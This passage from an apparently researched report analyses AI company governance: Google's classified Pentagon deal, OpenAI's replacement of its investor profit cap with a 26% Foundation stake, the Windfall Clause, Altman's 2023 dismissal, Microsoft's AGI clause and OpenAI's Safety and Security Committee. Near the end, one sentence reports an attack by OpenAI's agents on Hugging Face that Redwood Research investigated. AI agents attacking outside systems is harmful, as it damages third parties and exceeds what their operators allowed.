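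Google went further on April 27, 2026, when it amended its contract to allow classified work. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) cited a report that the Pentagon could use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Under the reported terms, the Pentagon should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the terms give Google no veto over how the government uses it, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

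The government has not released the contract, so outsiders can't determine how much these terms restrict the Pentagon. The BBC described them as limits. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the deal, considers them unenforceable because the words "should not" aren't binding. The qualification about human oversight may also apply to surveillance. If so, the Pentagon could monitor Americans en masse as long as a suitable person supervised. Google would have trouble enforcing even a strict ban. It sells a version of its cloud that is disconnected from outside networks, and if the Pentagon uses Gemini that way, Google can't see what soldiers ask the model to do.

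Google says that supplying commercial models on industry-standard terms is a responsible way to support national security. Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reports that Walker defended the Pentagon agreement to staff. Google also told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles and gives employees ways to raise concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

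Another argument for the deal is that an elected government, rather than a software company, should decide which lawful operations its military carries out. Refusing might also have achieved little, because OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon, which had just punished Anthropic for insisting on limits. But Google's claim to review such contracts is hard to reconcile with these terms. Reviewers who must weigh benefits against harms need to know roughly what the customer will do, and they can learn very little about that from "any lawful government purpose".

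### The researcher who left

Turner spent about two months trying to stop the agreement and describes the attempt in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. In February he and a few friends collected about 250 signatures from colleagues on a petition to Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner also hoped Dean would threaten to resign if Google signed, and infers from the final terms that Dean made no such threat.

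Turner then used his holidays to write a 25-page alternative. Under it, Google would refuse to supply AI that selected and attacked targets without human control, or that turned bulk data into intelligence on people nobody was already investigating. Google could still help with missile defence and logistics. The chief scientist would appoint seven senior staff to advise on contracts. Pichai could still approve an unethical deal by overruling them, but doing so would be more embarrassing because a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would disclose it.

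He sent it to Hassabis on April 1. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy people evaluate it, and they referred him to members of their teams. Those team members liked the idea but said he would not hear back for months. Google signed the deal less than four weeks later. By then, more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to reject classified work. Turner says that senior managers had assured him Google would never accept such terms, and that the company never announced the deal internally.

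Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Turner does not quote private conversations and saw only part of the negotiation. Google may have set his proposal aside for reasons nobody told him. But he quit without another job lined up, so he had little to gain from making the story up, and other departures suggest that he was not alone in his view. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts. In October, two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left Google. Kirsch told the BBC that the company's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for military and classified work.

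Employees had less effect than in 2018, when their protest led Google to abandon Maven and write the principles. But Turner cites reporting that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had backed out once before.

### Hassabis's influence

This record is a fair test of Hassabis's belief that he can protect safety better through influence inside Google than through a formal structure. He led the lab that built Gemini when Google dropped the weapons exclusion and when it signed the Pentagon agreement. If such influence protects earlier promises, it should have helped here, but the agreement's known terms show little sign that it did. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

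Influence inside the company does sometimes work. In February 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Nothing public connects Hassabis to that decision, but it shows that Google's reviewers can still stop a project whose purpose is obvious. They had much less to object to in the Pentagon agreement, because it names no particular use.

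It is also possible that Hassabis didn't lose the argument over weapons. He defended the 2025 revision in public and may have changed his mind about military work, as many thoughtful people have since Russia invaded Ukraine. That would mean he wasn't ineffective, but it would show another weakness of relying on influence. A promise that depends on one person's judgement lasts only until that person decides that circumstances have changed, even if he is sincere throughout.

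Google's formal arrangements did no better, but the health panel couldn't veto anything and the advisory council had no powers at all, so their failure is little evidence of how a board with real votes would have performed. Unlike Hassabis's private arguments with Pichai, the panel's work left a public record, so anyone can compare what it warned Google about in June 2018 with what happened in November.

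### The reorganisation of August 2026

Hassabis's influence became less certain in August 2026, when he handed over the daily running of the lab and became its chair. He still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Axios reported that the changes followed growing protest from DeepMind employees and months of delay to a new Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission to build AI responsibly "does not change", and that they had to operate with "absolute intention and velocity". Google (2026) repeats in its latest responsibility report that its AI Principles still guide its work, though they are no longer the ones its employees won in 2018.

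Google also moved a responsibility team of about 90 people to its global affairs group. The move could make the team more independent, since its members would no longer answer to managers who are trying to release Gemini on time. But the president of global affairs defended the Pentagon agreement to staff, and the group has its own reasons to keep governments happy. Whether the move helps or hurts the team depends mostly on whether it still sees models and contracts before Google commits to them, and whether anyone has to wait for its answer.

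## OpenAI's cap on investor profits and what replaced it

None of Google's arrangements changed who profited from its AI. OpenAI tried to do that in 2019 by limiting what investors could earn and promising any profit above the limit to a nonprofit. In October 2025 it removed the limit, and the nonprofit instead received about 26% of the company in ordinary shares.

A company can direct money toward a mission in several ways. It can promise a charity a fixed percentage of its profits, or give the charity shares to keep or sell. It can cap investors' profits, so that the charity receives nothing until investors reach their maximum and everything after that. It can also promise to share only extremely large profits, in which case it pays nothing unless it becomes richer than any business in history.

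### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff, so OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but each stake had a cap on its return, negotiated in advance. Anything the company earned beyond those caps belonged to the nonprofit. Investors also signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake.

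The first investors, who included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, could earn up to 100 times what they put in, so a $1 million investment could return at most $100 million (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI said this limit matched the risks the first investors were taking, and it expected to give later investors a lower multiple. Microsoft was not part of the first round and invested a few months later (Fortune, 2019).

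By 2021, Altman was saying that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects these later terms and concludes that OpenAI tended to negotiate caps with its investors rather than apply a single cap.

A low cap on returns can still allow large payouts if the investment is large. Suppose the first investors put in $100 million, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and a later investor puts in $10 billion with a cap of nine times. The first investors could receive up to $10 billion and the later investor up to $90 billion. The nonprofit would have to wait for $100 billion in payments, only a tenth of which would come under the 100-times cap.

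OpenAI's announcement did not give the order of payment. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, an investor research note, puts the earliest investors and employees first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit last. The technology writer Siegler describes Microsoft's share as 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment, and 49% after that. If Microsoft had $12 billion to recover, OpenAI would have to make $16 billion in profit before Microsoft's share fell, and Microsoft would then take $4.9 billion of the next $10 billion.

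The nonprofit would therefore be paid only after all the investors, including any who joined later. Investors' claims may also have been growing even without new investment. News reports from 2023, cited in the forum post, said that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI had not acknowledged this. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 620 times after ten years. If investors' claims started at $500 billion and the company was worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit could expect the other $500 billion. But if the company then grew by 10% a year while the claims grew by 20%, after a decade it would be worth $2.6 trillion, the claims would total $3.1 trillion, and the nonprofit would get nothing.

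Elon Musk raised the same difficulty in court in 2026, while suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that OpenAI had kept its agreements as long as it capped investors' profits. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk answered that "it depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was "really a for-profit". Musk owns a competing AI company, but he was right that the height of the cap matters, because a cap that investors never reach gives the nonprofit nothing.

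### What the nonprofit would receive

Let V be the total value OpenAI creates for everyone with a financial claim on it, and C the most that investors and employees can receive under their caps. With the cap, the nonprofit receives

max(0, V − C)

which is whatever remains after the capped claims, or nothing if V is smaller than C. With a 26% stake it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when V − C = 0.26V, so the cap pays the nonprofit more only when V exceeds C/0.74. If C is $500 billion, this happens at about $676 billion.

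| Total value (V) | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $500 billion is assumed because OpenAI has not published the sum of its investors' caps, and the comparison depends heavily on that figure. If all of the $180 billion that investors have put into OpenAI had come in under caps averaging five times the investment, C would be $900 billion and the break-even point about $1.2 trillion. In May 2026, The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put the company's value at $852 billion. At that value, the old claim would have been worth more than the stake if C were $500 billion, but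 would have paid nothing if C were $900 billion.

The formula also doesn't account for timing. The nonprofit would have received the excess over the cap only as OpenAI made profits, possibly decades from now, while a share has a price today. V may also differ between the two designs. If ordinary shares attract investors who would have refused capped ones, OpenAI can buy more computers and may become more valuable, which would make the nonprofit's 26% worth more.

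The nonprofit's 26% stake can shrink too, because selling new shares reduces existing owners' percentage of the company. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds but was about 27% after them. If future rounds reduced the nonprofit's stake by the same proportion, it would hold a little under 22%. The nonprofit would lose less value than that drop suggests, since the new investors' money would also make the company more valuable.

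### The warrant

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the warrant pays out if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and that the Foundation gets more shares the further the price exceeds that level. The share price would have to grow about 17% a year to reach it. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, according to *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*.

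The warrant gives back some of what the Foundation lost when the cap was removed, but only if OpenAI becomes extremely valuable. OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the time of the exchange, so the tenfold rise in share price that the warrant requires would take it to $5 trillion if it issued no new shares. At $2 trillion, the old claim in the example would have paid $1.5 trillion, while the stake would pay $520 billion and the warrant nothing. At $10 trillion the warrant would pay, but it would have to raise the Foundation's holding to 95% of the company to match the old claim.

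At the end of 2025, the Foundation reported $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If those rights are the warrant, it added about a fifth to the value of the Foundation's stake, and the equity and warrant together were worth about 31% of the company.

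### Earlier money against the largest gains

The best argument for the exchange is that the nonprofit might otherwise have waited a very long time for money. After nearly six years as the owner of everything above the cap, it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The timing matters a great deal for safety because research on controlling AI systems is useful before people build the dangerous ones, and money that arrives later can't pay for it in time.

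The nonprofit's stake is also harder to reduce now that it consists of shares. Under the cap, OpenAI could reduce what the nonprofit could expect to receive each time it raised money, by promising the new investor a high multiple of their investment. The Foundation now holds the same kind of stock as Microsoft and the employees, so a decision that dilutes its stake also dilutes theirs. The other owners gave something up too. Microsoft exchanged its claim on 49% of profits for about 27% of the shares, though its returns are no longer capped.

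The argument against the exchange is that OpenAI created the cap in case it achieved unprecedented success. In 2019 it expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. The nonprofit would then have received nearly all of that value. If the value were ten times the amount owed, for example, the nonprofit would have received 90%, compared with 26% now.

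People who expect AI to replace much human work care most about this case, because people would no longer share in the gains through wages. Suppose OpenAI creates $10 trillion in value and the nonprofit divides its share equally among eight billion people. If investor profits were capped at $500 billion, each person would get about $1,190. Under the nonprofit's 26% stake, each would get $325, plus whatever the warrant adds.

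The choice therefore depends on how likely an enormous success is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that V is $500 billion and a 10% chance that it is $10 trillion. The cap pays the nonprofit $950 billion on average and the stake pays $377 billion, but there is a 90% chance that the cap pays nothing. A charity that wants to fund safety research this decade should probably take the stake. One that mainly wants the public to share in an AI-run economy should keep the cap, if it trusts OpenAI to honour it when trillions of dollars are at stake. There is reason to doubt that OpenAI would, since it was already reported to be raising the limit.

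Ending the cap also removed any restraint it placed on racing, though that restraint was probably very weak in 2025. If C was anywhere near $500 billion, most investors were still far from their limits.

Whether the nonprofit received a fair price is still disputed. OpenAI says independent financial advisers helped the board and its directors approved the terms unanimously. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with the company, and California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes concessions meant to ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose. Musk asked a court to undo the exchange and sought up to $134 billion for the nonprofit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had taken something that belonged to a charity.

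### What the Foundation has pledged and spent

The Foundation is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, but it can't spend most of its $167 billion yet because little of it is available as cash (Dobler, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation ist mit 167 Milliarden Dollar die größte gemeinnützige Organisation*). In October 2025 the Foundation committed an initial $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without giving a deadline. To raise that much by selling shares, it would have had to sell about a fifth of its original stake.

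Actual spending has been much smaller. In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or about 0.025% of its year-end assets, although it had held the shares for only two months. 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from December 2026, reports that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars of it.

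A billion dollars is 4% of the $25 billion pledge. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. It is not legally a private foundation, so it can spend more slowly. A new charity has good reason to start slowly, since it needs staff who can tell good projects from bad ones, but the delay weakens the claim that the exchange gave the mission money when it was most needed.

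It is unclear how much goes to safety. The $25 billion pledge did not divide the money between health and AI resilience, and it described resilience as "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". That could include both a grant to protect hospitals from cyberattacks and research on preventing an AI system from escaping human control. The OpenAI Foundation now lists resilience as one of three programmes, alongside life sciences and support for civil society.

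Some of the OpenAI Foundation's largest announcements have been for scientific data and community organisations. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in September 2026 for scientific datasets that no single institution had enough reason to fund. Two weeks later, the Foundation announced $50 million for 163 community groups, arts organisations and newsrooms, following a first fund of the same size in 2025. These may be excellent uses of the money, and a cure for Alzheimer's disease would certainly serve OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. But money for medicine doesn't make OpenAI's own models safer, so the size of the Foundation's budget is a poor measure of what the company's success contributes to safety.

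### Google's 1% and the Windfall Clause

Google made a simpler promise when it went public in 2004. In a letter to prospective shareholders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin said they intended to give a foundation about 1% of Google's equity and profits "in some form", and hoped the foundation might one day do more for the world than Google itself. Google did much of this work through Google.org, which it ran as part of the company. This let Google.org invest in businesses and lobby governments as well as make grants, but Google kept control of the money.

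Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024, so a 1% share for that year would have been about $1 billion, roughly as much as the OpenAI Foundation approved in eight months. Google's shareholders could also easily accept the promise, because they kept the other 99% however rich the company became. The OpenAI Foundation has a larger share and a stronger legal position, since it owns its stock and doesn't have to rely on the founders' intentions.

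The Windfall Clause was designed for very large profits, of which a flat 1% would give away only a small part. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 in a report for a research centre at the University of Oxford. Long before it had such profits, an AI company would sign a contract to give away part of whatever it earned above a threshold. The threshold would be a fraction of the world's economic output, and the share the company owed could rise in steps, as income tax rates do.

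Suppose a company agrees to give away 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold is $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned in a year. If the company then makes a $2 trillion profit, it owes 20% of the $800 billion above the threshold, or $160 billion.

This design avoids one weakness of OpenAI's cap, which is that raising more money adds to the claims that come before the charity's. A threshold tied to the world economy doesn't change when the company brings in more investors. A company can also sign the clause without reorganising itself, and signing costs little because the payments are so unlikely.

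But the same condition that makes the promise cheap also makes it hard to rely on. A company that earned more than 1% of the world's income would have the best lawyers available and a great deal of influence over governments. It might move its profits into a business that never signed the contract, or offer to renegotiate. Someone else would need the legal right and the resources to enforce the contract. A charity that had received nothing so far would be in a weak position to do so, whereas the OpenAI Foundation at least starts with assets of its own.

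### A charity that lives on the company's shares

Taylor writes that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth. OpenAI presents this as an advantage, but it puts the Foundation in much the same position as the charity promised 80% of the invented lab's profit. A six-month delay that cost OpenAI $3 billion would cost the Foundation $780 million.

The Foundation's directors could feel this temptation without being greedy. They could sincerely believe that $780 million would pay for research that saves many thousands of lives, and that a delay would mean losing those lives. A delay that prevents $10 billion of harm would still be worth it, but the $10 billion is an estimate people can dispute, and well-meaning directors could easily give the more definite $780 million too much weight.

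The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the new structure, argues that it was never realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profits. It notes that most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where they are supposed to protect the mission while seeking a higher valuation. However, the Foundation has a duty to its mission and the power to appoint the company's directors, so its financial interest matters only if it affects how the Foundation uses that power.

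The old cap also had this problem, and in one respect it was worse, because it gave the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer big risks. Suppose OpenAI can follow a cautious strategy that makes it worth $600 billion, or a gamble that makes it worth either $1.1 trillion or $100 billion with equal probability, which is also $600 billion on average. With C at $500 billion, the capped nonprofit gets $100 billion from the cautious strategy and an average of $300 billion from the gamble, because investors bear most of the loss if it fails. A 26% shareholder gets $156 billion on average either way. The exchange therefore removed this incentive, although the warrant, which pays only after a tenfold rise, restores a little of it.

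The Foundation could reduce its dependence on OpenAI by selling shares and investing in other things, without weakening its power over the company. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this power comes from a separate class of stock, so the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still choose the board. They raise this as a risk for future investors, who could own part of a company whose controlling owner has no money in it. For the mission, it looks more like a benefit, because a Foundation that had already sold its shares would lose nothing from a delay, though it would also give up any future gains.

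The Foundation could sell its shares much more easily if OpenAI traded on a stock exchange, so it has its own reason to want the postponed listing to go ahead. A high share price would give it more to spend, and a safety scandal just before the sale would cost it billions.

People who receive the Foundation's money may also become more reluctant to criticise the company. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the news organisation ProPublica, calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), he counts $25 million in cash to newsrooms over the last few years, including grants from the Foundation's community fund. He thinks newsrooms need the money and should generally accept corporate gifts, but urges them to be clear-eyed about this donor. The Foundation says in *Supporting Communities* (2026) that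 recipients can use any company's AI tools or none, which answers the worry that the grants are a way to win customers. It does less to address the worry that reporters will hold back criticism because their newsroom hopes to get another grant next year.

Safety researchers who take no money from OpenAI can still depend on AI companies' share prices. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such funding, $40 billion a year, depends on two stock market listings. A lab that postponed its listing for safety reasons could therefore also delay funding for the people who check whether it is safe.

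## The OpenAI nonprofit's control over the company

The OpenAI Foundation's power to choose the company's directors matters more for safety than its money does. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its control of the business to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

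The nonprofit's board could hire and fire the chief executive without asking investors. Its six members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders had enough votes to remove Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and got almost no warning of his removal.

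On November 17 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. It gave no examples, so employees had to guess what he had done. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft then offered to hire both men and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the directors resigned.

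Microsoft's offer made the staff's threat to leave credible. They could have moved to a company that already had a licence to use OpenAI's models and owned the computers that ran them, whereas DeepMind's founders would have had to abandon their code and models if they had left Google. Many of OpenAI's staff also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Their letter shows how much leverage Altman had, but it is weaker evidence of whether the directors had misjudged him.

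The board could legally have refused to back down, since its duty was to humanity and not to employees or investors. But if nearly all the employees had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company, while they built the same systems at a company it couldn't influence. Even a director who cared only about the mission might have given in.

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats when Altman returned. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, by the law scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), concludes that the mechanism for holding OpenAI to its charter was "the one that lost". That describes the outcome fairly, but the board also used its power badly. It surprised OpenAI's most important partner and gave staff no evidence for its decision. Firing a popular chief executive is also about the most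 drastic thing a board can do. Researchers would have much less reason to quit if the board delayed one model by six months.

### Trust or safety

Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety, though people often describe it as a fight over AI safety. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had raised concerns about how Altman handled safety and commercial plans, but he was also accused of lying and abusive behaviour.

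The review isn't conclusive, because the board that commissioned it took office in the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. Trust and safety are also hard to separate, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. In 2026, Toner and McCauley testified about the decision, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Still, there is no good public evidence that the board was trying to stop a particular dangerous project. The episode shows that employees and a business partner can defeat a board with full legal authority, but it didn't test whether the board could have blocked an unsafe release.

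### Microsoft's rights and the AGI clause

The licence that made Microsoft's offer so powerful was supposed to exclude AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording and explains that Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", as quoted in *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft could profit from useful products developed before AGI, and the nonprofit could decide not to sell AGI at all.

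The clause depended on the definition of AGI, which OpenAI's charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Lawyers could dispute much of this wording. For example, a system that outperformed accountants and programmers but couldn't fix a pipe might qualify only if "work" excludes physical work. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried it would do so too early.

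In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. That maximum was about $100 billion. The report Willison quotes gives this as the whole definition, while The Decoder says the systems must also outperform people at most commercially valuable work. The companies did not disclose the agreement.

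The financial test made the clause much safer for Microsoft. Suppose OpenAI built a system that could do any scientist's job, but three rivals released similar systems the same month and competition pushed the price down to the cost of running them. The system would transform the world but might never be able to earn $100 billion, so Microsoft would keep its rights. The nonprofit could take the technology back only once it was valuable enough to pay the early investors in full. A source quoted by The Decoder said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI.

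Two later agreements removed most of what was left. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 regardless of technological progress.

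| | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What Microsoft loses when it does |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI | Its commercial rights |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI, subject to the $100 billion test | Its commercial rights, though one source said it kept everything developed by 2030 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, if the expert panel agrees | Exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to confidential research methods |
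| April 2026 | No longer relevant to the main terms | Apparently nothing; its licence runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive |

Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies. Two months before the April agreement, the companies had jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged. OpenAI's April summary doesn't mention the research methods, so AGI may still matter for them.

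The nonprofit lost less than the clause's original wording suggests. Declaring AGI would have limited what Microsoft could sell, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from releasing anything. The clause also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to threaten a declaration, since the threat could win it better terms. Through the two agreements, OpenAI gained Microsoft's support for its restructuring and the freedom to sell all its products through other cloud companies. Not For Private Gain nonetheless calls the end of nonprofit control over AGI "a poignant loss", because OpenAI had created its commercial arm to pay for that.

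In its 2025 summary of the new terms, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety guardrails" on models that come after AGI, but it doesn't explain what they are. Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft could still use its licence to release a dangerous model that the nonprofit had blocked.

### How the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control. The company would run itself, and the nonprofit would become a charity working on causes such as health care and education. A coalition of charities petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to intervene. In a letter to Bonta in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) replied that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". But by then it had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

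The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this reversal partly to prompting by Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. Jennings and Bonta could therefore threaten to sue even if OpenAI won over its investors and staff. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) lets a San Francisco court settle disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

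### Class N shares

The Foundation's control now rests on a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell control of itself, or weaken the Class N rights. Before agreeing to any of these, the Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but has no veto.

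Other shareholders also have some power over the board. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation holds 26% of the shares, so if each share has one vote and the Foundation objects, removal would need about 90% of the other shareholders' votes. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, two-thirds of shareholders' votes would be enough without it. Selling would therefore make it easier for investors to remove directors who had angered them, though investors still couldn't choose the replacements.

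Appointing directors is an indirect way to stop a release, as the 2023 board learned. The Foundation would have to find out about the problem, remove the directors who had approved the release, choose new ones, and hope they acted in time.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The agreements therefore also protect a more direct power, held by the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board. The committee oversees how the company develops and releases AI, and can order it to reduce a risk or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

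This is a clear improvement on DeepMind's ethics board, whose powers were never public. The California memorandum promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, but it leaves some uncertainty because it defines the committee's authority partly by referring to a September 2024 board document. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish that document.

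On safety and security issues, the agreements also require the company's directors to consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests, whereas directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation balance those interests with others. If the invented lab from the beginning of this report were OpenAI, its directors could not justify the early release by the $3 billion that waiting would cost investors. They would have to consider the harm to everyone, including the $9 billion that would fall on outsiders.

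But the rule only excludes arguments about shareholders' money, and a director who is worried about that money can usually justify the same vote by its benefit to humanity. For example, they could argue that delaying a release would let a careless rival take the lead or keep a useful model from doctors, and sometimes this would be true.

OpenAI must also decide which issues count as safety and security. Aguilar and Bracy note that the company's articles don't define the term. Releasing a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but denying chips to a safety team, as OpenAI reportedly did with Superalignment, could pass as ordinary budgeting. Not For Private Gain faults the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, which a company might use to oppose a safety law because compliance is expensive.

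In practice, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and then Altman, or someone acting for him, makes the first decision about whether it is safe enough to release. The committee has to notice when that decision is wrong. Not For Private Gain doubts that part-time directors can do this at a company with thousands of employees unless they have their own full-time staff and outside experts.

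*OpenAI Report Card* goes further and wrongly claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the committee adequate staff and resources. The memorandum does require the company to provide, free of charge, the employees and services that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors could therefore get the committee much more help if they wanted to, although employees borrowed from the company would be less independent than staff the Foundation hired itself.

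The attorneys general can enforce these duties by suing the nonprofit's directors for breaching their duty to the mission, for example if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This is an advantage over the ordinary rules for public benefit corporations, which let only stockholders sue. But the attorneys general are elected officials with limited time and technical knowledge, and they would probably learn about a bad decision only after the release.

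The agreements are also less firm about OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised that if a careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Delaware's attorney general announced that the company would use the charter's principles, while the California memorandum requires it to publish them. Not For Private Gain notes that the promise to assist a rival isn't in the company's certificate, so it doesn't legally bind the company. Nobody has explained how close to AGI the rival would have to be, or who at OpenAI would decide.

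### Compliance after one year

The attorneys general gave the Foundation one year to have a director besides Kolter who did not also sit on the company's board. On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline, it announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board.

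Christiano is a serious choice for the job. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026) reports his public warning that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI probably would not have picked him if it wanted a quiet committee. Christiano kept his government position and promised to recuse himself there from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

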